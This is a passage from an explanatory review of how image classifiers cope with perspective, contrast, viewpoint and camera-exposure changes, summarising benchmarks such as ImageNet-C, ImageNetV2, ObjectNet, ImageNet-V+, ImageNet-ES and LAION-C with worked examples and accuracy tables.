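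A second paper covers geometric changes too. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) computed overlapping scores among 40 corruptions and used a clustering program to group those with similar scores. Contrast and brightness changes formed one of the six groups, and spatial transformations formed another. They then measured how much accuracy 21 trained networks lost under each corruption. Across the networks, the losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same group and 0.10 if they were in different groups. A network's rank on one corruption was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank on a corruption from another group. The 0.10 is an average over all pairs of groups, so the value for contrast and geometry alone may be somewhat higher or lower.

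### Applying both transforms to the same pictures

Low overlap does not show how accurate a classifier is when a picture is both tilted and faded, as when a camera high on a wall looks down through fog. A tester can find out by measuring accuracy at every combination of tilt and contrast. Five angles in eight directions, plus the untilted picture, make 41 views, and six contrast factors for each view make 246 versions of every picture.

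Adding the accuracy losses from two transforms is a poor baseline for their combined effect. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on clean pictures, 70% under a certain tilt and 68% under a certain loss of contrast. Adding the losses of 10 and 12 points predicts 58% for the combination. But if the tilt spoils only pictures that the loss of contrast also spoils, the classifier would score 68% on the combination without any interaction between the transforms. At strong levels, addition can also predict a negative accuracy.

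The answers for individual pictures settle the matter. In this invented example, the classifier scores 51% on the combination.

| Right under tilt alone | Right under fading alone | Share of pictures | Share also right under both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 62% | 49% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 1% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 1% |
| No | No | 24% | 0% |

The classifier handles both transforms on 62% of the pictures when they are applied separately. The interaction is the 13% of all pictures on which it fails only when the transforms are combined. This test does not need a common severity scale for tilt and contrast, because it uses the same tilt and the same contrast factor alone and combined.

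The order of operations can create an interaction that does not come from the classifier. If the program fades the picture and then tilts it, a black border around the faded picture may be the strongest edge in the image, and cropping the border avoids this. Interpolation during the tilt also blurs fine detail slightly, and rounding a low-contrast picture to 8 bits may then remove that detail altogether. Repeating a few cells of the grid in floating point shows how much the rounding matters.

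The DeepG system described earlier also combines geometric and contrast changes, but its guaranteed accuracy applies to a whole range of combinations and does not show whether the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

### Altered pictures and new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* is the largest comparison of artificial and natural changes, testing 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Its natural test sets contain unmodified photographs that differ from ImageNet's in how people collected them. One of these sets is ImageNetV2, built by repeating ImageNet's collection process.

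More accurate networks usually do better on any new test set, so the study separates robustness from general accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of network $f$ on the standard pictures and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the new ones. Its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would have on the new pictures. The researchers estimated $\beta$ by fitting a line to 78 ordinary networks, after converting accuracies to log-odds.

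For example, suppose that ordinary networks fall from 80% to 68% and from 90% to 80%. A network that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points. The study also reports relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a training method causes. This helps identify methods that raise $\rho$ only by lowering standard accuracy.

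Effective robustness to image corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for the standard version, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.7 points, from −0.8 to −0.1. Training on contrast changes alone did not help. It lowered standard accuracy from 76.1% to 72.0% and left effective robustness at −0.4. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural test sets, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

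The study also correlates robustness to each corruption with effective robustness on each natural set. One set tests whether a network stays right on similar neighbouring frames of a video. When the pictures were not saved as JPEG files, effective robustness on this set had a correlation of −0.61 with robustness to contrast and 0.75 with robustness to elastic distortion. Networks trained on adversarial attacks probably explain much of the negative correlation, because they do well on the video frames and badly on low contrast.

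These two correlations also limit how closely contrast and elastic distortion can go together. If $a$ and $b$ are their correlations with the video set, the correlation between them can be at most

$$ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} = -0.46 + 0.52 \approx 0.07,$$

provided that the same networks lie behind both figures. Elastic distortion is not perspective, but this agrees with the separate groups that Laugros and colleagues found.

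Laugros and colleagues are more optimistic about artificial tests in general. They built thousands of random benchmarks from their six groups and compared the networks' accuracy losses on them with those on five natural sets. The average correlation with the natural sets was 0.67 for benchmarks of six corruptions drawn from only two groups, 0.72 for benchmarks with one corruption from each of the six groups, and 0.75 for those with three from each. A test limited to perspective and contrast also covers only two groups, so it is a narrow basis for predicting accuracy on new photographs.

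These correlations are much higher than 0.24, but the method does not subtract the effect of general accuracy. Laugros and colleagues state that their networks had comparable clean accuracies, yet the networks range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, which score 69.8% and 84.2% in the 2020 testbed. Some of the agreement may therefore arise only because better classifiers lose less accuracy on every kind of test.

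### Real changes of viewpoint

A flat warp can only move pixels that the photograph already contains. Suppose a cereal box 20 cm wide and 10 cm deep is photographed from the front at a distance. If the box is then turned by 30°, its front appears to narrow to about 17 cm and a 5 cm strip of its side comes into view, making up 22% of the visible width. Warping the original photograph narrows the front but cannot show the side. A curve for flat tilts may therefore make viewpoint changes look easier than they are. It may also make them look harder, because ordinary training photographs include boxes at an angle but few tilted prints of frontal boxes.

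ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in random rotations, with varied backgrounds and camera positions. In the 2020 testbed, which used the 113 ObjectNet categories that match ImageNet's, standard accuracy predicted ObjectNet accuracy well ($r^2 = 0.95$). The photographs are real, but they vary in several ways at once, so when a network fails on a chair lying on a bed, the cause may be the chair's pose or the bed. ObjectNet also cannot be used to find the angle at which accuracy reaches 50%.

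Computer graphics can change the viewpoint and nothing else. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, represented each object by a neural radiance field, a model built from photographs of the object from many sides that can draw it from any camera position. Their program then searched over three rotations and three shifts of the camera for views that increase a classifier's loss. It looked for several clusters of such views per object, where the earlier method ViewFool looked for one, because harmful views lie in separate regions. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-V+, has nearly 100,000 pictures. Because the program chose the views for their difficulty, accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy from a typical angle. The companion paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*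 (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), adds a method for guaranteeing a classifier's answer within a certain range of viewpoints.

People are very good at recognizing objects from unusual views if they have time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on images rendered from three-dimensional models of 51 objects, shown without backgrounds, upright and in random rotations. They chose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50%. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, while the best of five image classifiers scored 70.1%. Most of the vision-language models also did much worse than people, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

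The gap for classifiers is partly due to how the researchers chose the pictures. Nearly half of the rotated views were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. The best classifier scored 82% on the other views, which implies about 57% on EfficientNet's failures. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups to match that rate would put the best classifier at roughly 78%, still far below people.

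When Ollikka and colleagues showed each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the networks. Many comparisons of people and classifiers, including those on contrast, showed images for 200 milliseconds. A human limit for tilt measured with such short displays could be much too low for people who have longer to look.

### Real light and camera settings

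A photographer adjusts the shutter speed, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal), none of which changes contrast the way α does. Overexposure clips bright areas, underexposure pushes dark areas towards black, and a high ISO adds noise.

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested these settings directly. They displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For its test set, they photographed 1,000 pictures at every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, and with automatic exposure. The table gives the accuracy of five of their networks on 200 categories.

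| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average over 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g, which had by far the largest training collections, lost the least. The low scores under automatic exposure are surprising, but Baek and colleagues point out that cameras are designed to take pictures people like, not pictures that are easy to classify. The set-up may also contribute, since a camera that adjusts for the dark room could overexpose the bright screen.

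As with any severity scale, the average over the 27 settings depends on the chosen range, and a narrower range would give much higher averages. From the darkest combination to the brightest, ISO rises by a factor of 64, shutter time by 250 and aperture area by about 10, so the recorded signal would grow by a factor of roughly 160,000 if nothing clipped. Some pictures lost their essential features entirely.

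This grid is also a published example of an interaction, because the effect of room light depends on how the camera is set. Under automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the network. With manual settings, it changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

Gains on artificial corruptions did not carry over to these photographs. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to a ResNet-50's training raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its ImageNet-ES accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. Training on photographs from the same room raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8% and ImageNet-C accuracy by 0.8 points. Most of the ImageNet-ES gain may be specific to this camera and screen.

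Unlike most objects, a screen gives off its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting. Because the prints are flat, the photographs cannot show how light from one side casts a shadow across an object. A similar set-up could check a perspective curve by photographing prints at measured angles. If accuracy on those photographs matches accuracy on digital warps, the warps imitate a tilted flat surface well. Any further loss of accuracy on real objects would then come from depth, hidden sides and shadows.

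### Transforms that the training pictures already contain

Ordinary data augmentation often includes contrast changes, and some developers add perspective warps. This exposure can affect test results, since Chhipa and colleagues report that training with their warp improved accuracy on ImageNet-PD by about 10%.

Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they suspected that the distortions in ImageNet-C are now familiar to classifiers trained on web pictures. Its six distortions are deliberately artificial, such as mosaics made of other pictures. Besides searching the LAION collection for similar images, they measured the distance between collections by comparing a network's internal responses to them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Many of the 58 models they tested had similarly high accuracy on ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C.

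This evidence supports their suspicion but does not prove it for contrast. An image can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar, and Li and colleagues deliberately made their strongest levels very hard. The distance compares whole collections, so it cannot show how many washed-out photographs LAION contains or how much a classifier learned from them.

Other results in the same paper suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation. One LAION-C distortion, the closest of the six to a contrast test, brightens and darkens alternate squares of a picture. A large web-trained classifier scored 88.2% on this distortion before any training on it. Across the six distortions, the best models roughly matched or beat the best of 19 people, although picking the best of 58 models gives the models an advantage. The models also made different mistakes from people, so they probably relied on different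 cues.

A tester can check whether a classifier's tolerance comes from familiarity by comparing its accuracy on a common transform and a rare one of similar strength. For contrast, the tester could fade pictures towards grey and towards magenta with the same α. Haze and dirty lenses often fade photographs towards grey but hardly ever towards magenta. If accuracy is about the same on both, the tolerance is unlikely to come only from training on hazy photographs. A large drop on magenta is harder to interpret, because the colour itself may cause errors. Training a copy of the network on magenta-faded pictures would show how much of the drop such training can remove.
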